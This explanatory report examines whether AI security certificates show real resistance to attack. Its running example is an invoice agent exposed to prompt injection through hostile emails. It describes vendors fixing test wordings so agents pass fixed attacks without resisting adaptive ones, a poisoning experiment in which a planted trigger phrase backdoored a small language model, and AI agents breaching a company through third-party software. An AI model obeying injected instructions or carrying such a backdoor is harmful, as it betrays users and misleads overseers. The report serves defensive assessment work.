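Anyone can read the AIUC-1 requirements, and certified vendors can display a badge. Since June 2026, vendors listed in the public STAR registry have also been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to AIUC-1.

The vendor receives the test results in an audit report. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells AI customer service agents, advises buyers to ask for this report instead of relying on the badge. It also advises them to check which product the report covers, which edition of the standard the auditor used and how the agent performed. Zeltser would also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

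AIUC-1 discourages vendors from publishing much. B001 calls for restricted access to test records, and B003 calls for limits on public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics. These limits make sense because a detailed report could help an attacker. But a vendor could publish the overall success rate for prompt injection and the effort that went into the testing without revealing any of the emails that succeeded.

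### BSI's three schemes

BSI launched three AI assessments of its own on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them.

The first scheme covers biometric systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. BSI reviews the technical documents and the provider's quality management, and examines the model and its data where applicable. A positive result is eventually meant to lead to a legally recognised certificate, but BSI is still seeking the official designation it needs to issue one. For now, the scheme is a pilot that helps providers prepare.

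BSI's second scheme tests finished applications built on language models, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language, and how good the summaries are. The customer receives an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement. For the invoice company, the test could show how often the agent misreads the amount on a genuine invoice. None of the listed measures covers resistance to attack, so an agent could score well and still follow instructions in a hostile email.

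The third scheme assesses how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. BSI bases it on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international guidance standard ISO/IEC 23894. A successful developer gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to use a BSI mark. The certificate could be evidence that the invoice agent's vendor manages prompt injection methodically, but not that the agent resists it. Although the assessment concerns a product, it is closer to a control audit than to a behavioural test.

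### Singapore's accreditation of testers

Singapore has chosen to assess firms that test AI systems rather than the systems themselves. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a government-linked non-profit responsible for the programme, planned to launch it by the end of September. It is unclear whether the programme opened on schedule.

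The assessors will check a testing firm's technical competence against guidelines that Singapore published in January. These set out five main risks of applications built on language models, the tests for each and how to interpret the results. A firm must also be in good standing, financially sustainable and ready to operate. Accreditation will be free. Seven firms, including EY and PwC, have already shown interest.

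The company could hire an accredited tester to attack the invoice agent with its real tools, permissions and payment caps in place. This would not by itself make the agent safer, but it might be more useful than a certificate the vendor obtained for a standard configuration. The company would have to pay for the test. It would also have to decide how much effort the test should involve, because accreditation shows that a firm can test well but doesn't guarantee that it will spend long enough on a particular job.

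### Statistical evidence from TÜV SÜD and QuantPi

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has partnered with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems without access to their parameters or training data. TÜV SÜD can use the results, which QuantPi reports with confidence limits, as evidence when it assesses a product. QuantPi's quality system follows ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, but that does not mean QuantPi is accredited under it.

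The partners are starting with robots and other machines. A tester might vary the lighting in a warehouse, the position of boxes and the movements of workers, then estimate how often a robot fails to stop for a person. The confidence limits on that estimate are meaningful if the tests represent the conditions the robot will meet. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that such environments are difficult to model and test in full.

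These failure rates, like others, are better suited to accidents than to attacks. The same software could still count how many emails in a fixed hostile set succeeded against the invoice agent and calculate correct confidence limits for that set. TÜV SÜD does not present the arrangement as a measure of resistance to adaptive attackers.

### How the schemes compare

The table compares the schemes on what a buyer would need to know. "Not stated" means the scheme's public description does not cover the point.

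| Scheme | In scope | Attacker assumed | Number reported | Trigger for retesting | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent the vendor chooses | One who uses known kinds of attack, with no stated skill, time or budget | Pass and fail rates by risk category | Every quarter, with a full audit every year | A badge, and the report if the vendor shares it |
| BSI, biometric systems | A high-risk system, its documents and the provider's quality management | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No formal certificate during the pilot |
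| BSI, language model performance | A finished application | None in the listed measures | Measures of quality, such as correctness | Not stated | An evaluation, if the vendor shares it |
| BSI, risk management | The management of one product's risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A certificate and a mark |
| Singapore's programme | A testing firm | Depends on each job | None for any AI system | Depends on each job | The firm's accreditation |
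| TÜV SÜD and QuantPi | At first, AI in machines and industrial products | Not stated | Performance with confidence limits | Not stated | Any certificate that the evidence supports |

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes that combines a certificate for a particular agent with regular attacks on it. However, it does not define its attacker as the Common Criteria do, so two certified agents may have been tested against very different attackers.

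### Passing the test and resisting attack

Critics can object that any standard set of tests shows vendors what to fix, so vendors learn to pass the tests without becoming much harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of gap in MetaSecAlign, which resisted fixed attacks but not adaptive ones. Under AIUC-1, AIUC helps vendors close gaps before the tests, and Fin describes vendors fixing the weaknesses that the tests reveal before they receive the final report. ElevenLabs also helps write the voice-agent requirements that its own products have to meet.

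Fixing weaknesses is the main purpose of a test, so none of this is improper, but it makes the final score hard to interpret. Suppose AIUC sends the invoice agent 500 hostile emails and 15 succeed, a rate of 3%. The vendor makes changes, and all 500 emails then fail, which brings the score to 0%. The agent is much safer if the vendor fixed the underlying problem, but if it only blocked the wording of those 15 emails, new ones may still succeed about 3% of the time.

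Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may run only public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts. Leung considers that a useful start, but wants tests that fit each application's tools, data flows and likely threats.

Supporters of AIUC-1 can answer much of this objection. Limebear explains that the requirements depend on what an agent can do, so a voice agent faces voice-specific attacks, and that AIUC models its scenarios on real incidents and keeps updating them. A tailored test for the invoice agent could include a forged request to change a bank account, which a generic collection of jailbreaks would probably miss. New scenarios each quarter also make it harder for a vendor to rely on old fixes.

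However, tailoring tests to each agent and refreshing them makes results harder to compare. If the attack success rate falls from 3% to 1% between quarters, the agent may have improved or the new emails may have been easier to resist. Two vendors' rates may also differ because their tests were different. A certifier could deal with this by keeping part of the test the same for every agent and changing the rest, without showing vendors either part in advance.

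A more serious weakness is that scenarios based on past incidents do not include attacks that nobody has used yet. Johann Rehberger, for example, designed a new attack for Claude Code's set-up. To find such attacks, testers have to adapt their attempts to the agent's defences. AIUC-1 lists red teaming among its methods, so its testers may do this, but the requirements do not specify how long they should do it for.

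AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform an institution's judgement and never replace it, and that relying on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If thousands of companies use agents that passed the same tests, one attack that the tests missed could work against many of them at once.

The invoice company could learn more from an AIUC-1 report if it included the attack success rate before the vendor made fixes, the success rate of new attacks afterwards, and the hours testers spent adapting those attacks. A fall from 3% to 0.2% on emails the vendor had never seen would be good evidence of a real improvement.

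## Whether certificates track real security

Schemes that test AI systems are so new that there is little record of how often certified systems come to harm. Certificates for ordinary computer security have a longer record, and some of it supports the third premise in the case for certifying limits, that a certifier can report its findings in a form buyers can trust. But in at least one scheme, buyers who looked for the certificate did worse than buyers who ignored it.

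### What Cyber Essentials can stop

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies basic security. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of its systems. The scheme addresses common attacks that use freely available tools, but not targeted attacks.

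*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, assessed which attacks these controls would stop. They picked 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public vulnerability database over two years. They then studied four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, to see which flaws applied to each. Two researchers, working separately, judged whether the controls would prevent an attacker from exploiting those flaws.

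Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69%), partly with 40 (29%) and not at all with two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until its software or hardware supplier released a fix.

This assessment was done on paper because small firms have no spare systems for testing live attacks. It also assumed that the firms applied the controls almost perfectly, and it left out phishing, dishonest staff and targeted attacks. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, credits the controls with protecting against up to 99% of flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure comes from an earlier report on the same research and appears to include flaws that the controls only partly protect against.

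The controls could not address two of the flaws, which were built into a product and had no fix. Prompt injection is also this kind of flaw, because no security update can remove it.

### What the insurance claims show

Insurance data suggest that certified organisations suffer far fewer incidents. Pye Tait Consulting quotes an NCSC figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cyber security minister put the difference at 92% and said the government could "now prove" the scheme worked. A 2026 UK government press release repeated the figure and the conclusion.

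The figures would prove this only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which is unlikely. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Large private businesses were far more likely to have one, at about 31%, than businesses with fewer than ten staff, at 0.2%.

Certified firms could make far fewer claims than other firms even if certification had no effect, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, whether or not they are certified. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, 1.45% of certified firms will claim in a given year, compared with 8.2% of the others, which is 82% fewer claims. This example assumes a big difference between the two groups, so differences in which firms get certified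 probably explain only part of the real gap, but nobody can tell how much from the published percentages.

The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case with less self-selection. A large wealth management company asked its whole network of more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents then fell by around 80%. The request reached careless firms as well as careful ones, so this is better evidence that certification itself helps. But the NCSC doesn't compare these firms with similar ones outside the network, where incidents may also have fallen.

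Claims data also depend on which losses insurers cover. Many certified organisations get a free policy with their certificate. According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, this policy pays up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen through cyber fraud. If the claims data come from policies like this one, they would not include £40,000 stolen through false invoices.

The cause of the gap matters less to a buyer than to the government. If the invoice company only wants a careful vendor, a certificate that careful vendors tend to hold is useful even if they learned nothing from getting it. But the certificate becomes a weaker signal when customers start to demand it, because careless vendors then get certified too. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of certified organisations had first sought the certificate mainly because government contracts required it.

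### What certified organisations report

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. The survey did not count attacks, because many organisations experience few or do not report them. The 82% therefore measures satisfaction more than security. The certifiers themselves also forwarded the invitations to take part, and Pye Tait Consulting could not match the two groups in detail.

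Certified organisations also thought they would have adopted the controls anyway, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 on a scale of 1 to 10, depending on the control. If they are right, certification changed little, and most of the gap in insurance claims reflects the kind of firm that seeks certification. But they may be overestimating that likelihood. One large employer told the researchers that nobody would have monitored its 500 to 600 outdated machines without Cyber Essentials.

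The survey gives weaker support for using the certificate to manage suppliers. Among organisations that used it this way, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell. Yet 48% of certified organisations spent less time checking a supplier that held the certificate. Checking less can save money, but it removes a safeguard if the certificate is a poor guide to the supplier's security.

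Of 53 organisations that held the more prestigious ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% admitted that they met only some of the five basic controls that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small, but it suggests that a vendor can have an orderly process for managing security and still lack some basic controls.

Even fully certified organisations can be breached. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation at the University of Strathclyde, notes high-profile compromises of British organisations that held Cyber Essentials at the time. Such breaches are unsurprising because the scheme is aimed at unsophisticated attacks, and a few known cases cannot show whether certified organisations are more secure on average.

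### How a trust seal can attract the wrong firms

Certification can also attract the firms that least deserve it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A website with a good reputation gains little from a badge, while a dubious one may gain a lot. If the badge is easy to get, dubious sites will be more eager to buy it, and the sites that display it may be worse than average.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for it in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. For a seal to be good news, trustworthy sites must be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

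P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor to determine which sites were trustworthy. The company's software visited websites automatically, entered a new email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

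| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe was the best-known certifier, but its seal was more common on untrustworthy sites (about 0.38%) than on trustworthy ones (0.17%), so seeing it should have made a visitor more suspicious. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

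TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. These facts describe the certification procedure and do not contradict Edelman's figures for how the sites behaved afterwards. TRUSTe's better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. But visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and few would have known that the rules allowed this.

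Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years. The membership became less trustworthy over time. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the older members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are approximate.

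Sites with the BBBOnLine seal did better, perhaps because its staff examined applicants more closely. With only 287 sites, however, the difference from the average could be due to chance. Stricter checking also limited the scheme's growth. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported 631 certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI buyers who can't tell good systems from imitations discount every vendor's claims, so a vendor that pays for red teaming can't charge more for a safer product. A vendor that publishes its weaknesses also gives competitors and lawyers information they can use against it. The paper proposes independent certification as the solution. TRUSTe's history suggests that certification may leave buyers with a similar problem, because those who can't judge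 AI systems may be no better at judging certifiers.

### Payment devices with a borrowed reputation

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal on which customers typed their PINs. The Common Criteria specification for such devices required them to resist attempts to tap the PIN. An attacker could tap the i3300 by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back of the device had room for the tapping equipment.

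Vendors advertised the i3300 as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work or issued a certificate. The banks' trade association ran its own scheme and called approved devices "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would notice. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had done the work, and their request for its report was refused. The case is evidence about schemes that drop independent review, not about certificates issued after such a review. An AI vendor that describes its agent as "assessed against" a standard may also be relying on customers to mistake an assessment for a certificate.

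A second device, the IBM 4758, did have a real certificate. Banks used it to protect cryptographic keys, and it reached the highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. The evaluators examined its tamper-proof casing and core software, but not the program that decided which keys the device would release. That program let an attacker join two short keys, which a computer could find by trial and error in about two days, into one long key. The device treated the long key as strong and used it to encrypt the bank's most valuable keys for export. The attacker, who knew both halves of the long key, could then decrypt all the exported keys.

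The IBM 4758's certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover the part the banks' security depended on. Murdoch and colleagues recommend reviving the distinction between certifying a design and certifying an installation, which was made in a 1970 report for the US Defense Department. An installation certifier would visit the invoice company and check that the agent, its payment caps and the staff procedures worked together as the vendor's certificate assumed.

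### When the examined party pays

Under an earlier American scheme, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself and had good reason to be strict, since it was responsible for the secrets those products would protect. Under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and naturally prefers one that works fast and asks few questions. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business as a result.

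A vendor can try one certifier after another until it gets a pass, a practice often called auditor shopping. This can undermine a scheme even if every certifier is fairly good. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 20% chance of passing a flawed invoice agent, and their judgements are independent. A vendor willing to try all five has a 67% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8^5). Buyers see only the pass unless somebody publishes the failures.

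Government bodies review the laboratories' reports before issuing Common Criteria certificates, and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a licence had been withdrawn. This could mean either that the threat was empty or that milder forms of supervision had kept standards up.

A lenient certificate may harm people who never see it. Banks have cited certification in disputes with customers over card fraud while withholding the reports, which makes it hard for a customer's expert to look for gaps. Similarly, the invoice company's suppliers would suffer from a leak of their bank details, but they chose neither the agent nor the firm that certified it.

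### Two cases from 2026

Certificates can also rest on invented evidence. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary from May 2026, discusses a report in the business magazine Inc. about Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's findings on an organisation's security and privacy controls, and many buyers treat it as a certificate. According to Inc., a whistleblower alleged that Delve had produced fraudulent audit reports, fabricated evidence of controls and made hundreds of customers look compliant. Delve disputed parts of this account, and the matter was unresolved in May.

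If the allegations are true, reading the reports closely might not have helped buyers much, because a good forgery contains what a genuine report would. Mondaq advises buyers to ask who did the audit, whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, and what the audit covered and when. It adds that buyers should be curious if no incidents were found across hundreds of organisations.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic in October 2026 through flaws in third-party business software, reaching salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details, but not to its source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before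 Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day.

It is unclear which security certificates Anthropic held at the time, or whether any covered the software concerned, so the intrusion is not evidence that a certificate failed. It does show why buyers should ask about their suppliers' suppliers. Before the intrusion, Such and colleagues had warned that a firm with every control in place still depends on the security of the online services it uses. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, saw a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software vendors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

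The case also suggests that a clean test result can be weak evidence of security. Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days without success before its AI agents got in within 12 hours. A certifier who stopped before the agents were used would have had nothing to report. But by Anthropic's account, the researchers first attacked Anthropic's own software and only later turned to third-party tools, so the change of target may explain the success more than the change from people to AI.

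### Proposals for keeping certifiers honest

Accreditation is the usual answer to doubts about certifiers, and Singapore plans to use it for firms that test AI. It can exclude incompetent firms, but vendors can still choose among the rest. Assessors can also be too close to their customers. The company that runs Cyber Essentials has accredited more than 340 certification bodies, and many of these were praised by customers for helping them pass. Such help probably improves security more than simply failing the customer would, but it also gives the assessor a stake in the result. A certifier of AI agents could avoid this by having one firm advise the vendor and another decide whether to certify the agent.

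Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal, so it could mostly ignore its own mistakes. Liability would give a certifier a reason to refuse bad applicants, but would also raise its prices and encourage it to promise less. A cautious certifier might certify the invoice agent's payment caps but not its resistance to prompt injection. Courts would also need to decide whether a certifier missed an attack through carelessness or because the attack was new.

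It would be cheaper for regulators to collect and publish complaints about certified firms. This works well for spam, which people notice, but a company may never learn that its agent has leaked its suppliers' prices. Certifiers of AI systems could also publish failed evaluations, which would expose vendors that tried several certifiers until one passed them. Some vendors would then avoid certification for fear of failing publicly, and these might include the ones buyers most need to know about.

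Another proposal is to give control of a certification scheme to people who serve the public interest, or to those who bear the losses. Good intentions are not enough to make this work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped to found TRUSTe but later told US regulators that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Another co-founder, Esther Dyson, complained that TRUSTe lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. As long as a certifier depends on fees from the firms it certifies, being strict will cost it money. Public funding would remove that pressure, though a government agency might struggle to keep up with vendors that release a new model every few months.

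Murdoch and colleagues question whether manufacturers should be free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification. Assigning certifiers at random within a scheme would prevent vendors from picking a lenient one, but AI vendors could still pick a lenient scheme, because several already exist and no law requires most AI vendors to use any of them.

Comparing certifiers' findings on the same agent would help identify lenient ones. A certification scheme could send an invoice agent to several certifiers without telling them it was a test. However, certifiers who all use the same collection of hostile emails will agree and may all be wrong. The scheme could instead plant a weakness of known difficulty in the agent, such as a tendency to obey emails that imitate a message from the finance director. A certifier that missed it would have to explain why before a vendor submitted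 an agent with a real weakness.

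## What a certificate could tell an organisation about its limits

Buyers need a certificate they can act on as well as trust, and a plain pass gives them little to act on. Suppose a certifier passes any agent that resists 99% of hostile emails, and the invoice agent qualifies. All buyers see the same pass, including those who could not tolerate the worst case of £40,000 in false payments. They also don't learn that the loss from a leak of supplier data is uncapped. If the agent failed, they would not learn that its payment caps work.

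To show a company where its limits lie, a certifier would have to state:

- the scope of evaluation, so that the company can check that it uses the same agent
- the attacker whom the testers imitated, including their skill, time, tools and knowledge
- a bound on each risk, in a unit the company can compare with its tolerance
- the conditions of use on which each bound depends
- the risks that the assessor could not bound
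- the events that end the certificate's validity

### Recording a risk that nobody can bound

In R-BED, the method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava requires assessors to record each residual risk as an upper bound or as an "explicit abstention", a statement that they cannot bound it. They must never record a risk as zero just because nobody has measured it.

R-BED's risk equation shows why this matters. If an assessor has an upper limit U for each of its three factors (the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm and the size of the loss), the product limits the expected loss:

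E[L] ≤ U_F × U_H × U_S

For false payments, the assessor can set both probabilities to 1 and still get a limit of £40,000. For a leak of supplier data, the company's most serious risk, U_S is missing. A spreadsheet that treats an empty cell as zero would calculate the expected loss from a leak as zero.

Srivastava also separates a clean test result from a proven claim. In an invented example, a customer service agent can issue refunds, and the assessor decides before testing that at most 10% of attempts to force an excessive refund may succeed. Testers make 25 attempts, and all fail. But 25 attempts cannot rule out a success rate of 13.7%, by a slightly more cautious formula than the usual 95% bound, so the claim stays "unresolved". The developers add a separate authorisation check, and independent testers make 60 attempts, which also all fail. The upper bound on the success rate is now 6%,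 below the 10% limit, so the claim counts as supported for that version of the system.

When a serious risk is unresolved, R-BED allows an organisation to use the system only if a control outside the model blocks the route to harm. A small trial is not enough, because even if the invoice company tried its agent on only 5% of its invoices, one hostile email among them could still expose every supplier's bank details.

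### What to do outside the certified conditions

A certificate is more useful if it includes instructions for when it stops applying. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes a certificate based on a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which a model's answers and the explanations for them are both reliable. The certificate records whether the model is inside the envelope, on its boundary or outside, and prescribes whether to answer, abstain, pass the case to a person or switch to a simpler system.

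The certificate is valid only while three measurements meet their thresholds: how often the model's set of plausible answers includes the correct one, how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's calculations, and how stable that explanation is.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicted which messages in Telegram channels about a war would be widely forwarded. They trained it on messages from January. By May the news had changed, and the model's plausible answers included the correct one in 82% of cases, down from 93%. The certificate would have lapsed in February, when that share dropped just below its 90% target. Confident wrong answers then rose from 2% to 9% by May.

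This kind of monitoring is better at detecting gradual change than attacks, because a hostile email can look like any other. The invoice company would do better to use conditions that ordinary software can check, such as the model's version number and the daily cap. If one of these changed, the payment software could stop the agent and send its invoices to a clerk.

Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that two models can give identical results in every test of their answers before deployment, even if one has a backdoor that makes it fail later. They then planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one category of a small language model's training examples. The attack worked 99% of the time, compared with 39% for an unpoisoned model, while results on clean data hardly changed. Their audit of the model's explanations also missed the backdoor, because the clean inputs never activated it. A certifier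 who finds no backdoor in the invoice agent should therefore abstain instead of reporting a low risk.

### A certificate for the invoice agent

The certificate below combines these ideas. Its test results are invented. The 0.06% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate after 5,000 attacks that all failed.

| Part of the certificate | What the certifier states | Decision it supports |
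|---|---|---|
| Scope | One copy of the agent, with its current model, instructions, email tool and finance tool, as installed at the company | Deploy this set-up only |
| Attacker tested | Two experts working for 20 days, with the agent's instructions, a rented copy of the model and an automated attack program | Pay for a longer test if likely criminals would do more |
| Misfiled invoices | 12 of 1,000 hostile emails succeeded, so at most about 2% of emails like these would; a clerk can correct each mistake in minutes | Accept |
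| False payments | At most £40,000 between reconciliations, even if every attack succeeds | Keep or lower the cap, and transfer any loss above tolerance |
| Leak of supplier data | None of 5,000 hostile emails succeeded, so at most 0.06% of emails like these would; no bound for other attacks or for the size of the loss | Avoid, by removing the agent's access to bank details |
| Backdoor in the model | No bound on its likelihood; the £40,000 limit on payments still applies | Give the agent no new power without a cap |
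| Conditions of use | Staff reconcile every second day, weekends included, and recognise false invoices; the allowance resets at the same time; one cap covers all copies of the agent; the agent cannot raise the cap, pay by another route or edit order records; staff can stop it at once | Check the settings, and test staff with planted false invoices |
| If a condition fails | The payment software stops the agent | Have a clerk ready to take over |
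| End of validity | After 90 days, or when the model, instructions, tools or permissions change, or somebody publishes an attack that works on the agent | Schedule a new test |
| Shared dependencies | The model and its provider, which many other companies use; the certifier has not assessed a failure that affects them all | Ask the insurer whether it covers such a failure |

The entry for supplier data should include both the number and the abstention. A manager who saw only "at most 0.06%" might accept the risk, even though the figure does not apply to a criminal who uses a new kind of attack.

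If the company removed the bank details, the agent would still have access to the agreed prices, which it uses to check invoices. The company could move that check into the payment software, which would show the agent only whether an amount matched. An attacker who controlled the agent would then have to guess each price, and the software could limit the number of guesses. Without this change, the company's leaders would have to accept a risk of unknown size or stop using the agent for this work.

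### Which statements lapse after a change

A change to the agent does not necessarily cancel the whole certificate. Under R-BED, the assessor lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on and grades each component as critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires only a review. The effects are one step milder for a relevant component and milder again for a peripheral one.

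The table applies this approach to two possible changes to the invoice agent.

| Statement | The vendor installs a new model | The vendor adds a tool for looking up contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled invoices: at most about 2% | Lapses | Needs a retest |
| False payments: at most £40,000 | Stands | Stands once the certifier confirms that the tool cannot make payments or edit order records |
| Leak of supplier data: at most 0.06% of emails like those tested | Lapses | Lapses |
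| Leak of supplier data: no bound for other attacks or for the size of the loss | Stands | Stands, and now includes contracts |
| Backdoor: no bound on its likelihood | Stands | Stands |

The limit on false payments still holds with a new model because the test of the caps does not involve the model. In the refund example, by contrast, Srivastava lists the model as a critical component for the evidence about excessive refunds, so a major model update invalidates that evidence even though the authorisation check is separate software that has not changed. Certifiers can avoid some retesting by designing each test to depend on as few components as possible.

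After a model change, the company has no current figure for leaks until somebody repeats the attacks. A program could resend the 5,000 emails overnight, but the two experts would need another 20 days to adapt their attacks to the new model.

Small changes are harder to handle because ten minor edits to the agent's instructions might together change its behaviour, even if none would require a retest on its own. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED does not model this build-up, so a certificate also needs a fixed expiry date. The 90 days used here is R-BED's default maximum for the risks that need the closest monitoring, but it is illustrative and not based on data.

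### Whether an insurer would pay

A company that cannot bear a £40,000 loss could try to insure part of it. R-BED requires assessors to record insurance as a transfer of risk, not a reduction in harm. In 2026 it was also unclear which policies would pay.

The clearest exclusions were in general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and similar claims by other people. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, released its first exclusions for generative AI in January (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). By July more insurers were filing to use them, but nobody yet knew how widely they would do so (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for claims tied to "any actual or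 alleged use" of AI (aicentral, *The coverage gap*).

Cyber insurance matters more to the invoice company, and cyber insurers were less inclined to exclude AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, likewise says that AI exclusions were not yet common in cyber policies.

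A policy without an exclusion may still not cover a false payment. Cyber policies often require unauthorised access to a computer system, but somebody who sends an AI agent a hostile email never logs in, and the agent pays with its own valid credentials. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with what insurers say publicly about 26 products and exclusions, and treats whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access as an open question.

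Cover for social engineering, in which a criminal deceives somebody into paying, may not apply either. Mondaq's *When Your Cyber Insurer Sends You In Circles* describes wording that applies when an employee relies on a fraudulent instruction, and the invoice agent is not an employee. The company should therefore describe the exact event to its insurer before it happens and get the answer in writing. It could take an accurate description from the certificate.

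The payout also depends on how the insurer counts events. Stewarts points out that thousands of actions by an agent could count as one event or many. Suppose the invoice company pays the first £5,000 of each loss itself, and an attacker gets it to pay eight false invoices of £5,000 each. The insurer pays £35,000 if they count as one event and nothing if they count as eight.

Insurers are most willing to cover risks that a company has already limited. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the economist Martin Eling, who found that operational errors with clear causes and limited losses may be insurable. Losses with unclear responsibility, extreme scenarios with little historical data and failures across many organisations are much harder to insure. The £40,000 limit on false payments would make that risk easier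 to price, but the leak of supplier data has no such limit. Infosecurity Magazine says that a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, so it might cover only a small part of the losses from a large leak.

### One flaw, many certified companies

Even an accurate certificate for each company would not show how likely the companies are to suffer losses together. Suppose 1,000 certified companies use agents built on the same model, and each has a 1% chance of losing £40,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth £400,000 in total, and will hardly ever see more than 25.

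Now suppose that all the losses would come from a single flaw, which attackers have a 1% chance of finding in a given year. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but if attackers find the flaw, it faces 1,000 claims worth £40 million in total. The average cost and the risk stated on each company's certificate are the same in both cases.

Three providers already supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). AIUC, which led the report, sells both certification and insurance. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims stemming from one provider's error.

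Trout and colleagues consider failures of upstream model providers uninsurable for now, so they advise insurers to exclude the resulting losses. This is reasonable for an insurer that has to stay solvent. But if a newly discovered attack worked on every agent built on one model, the invoice company's policy might not cover its loss.

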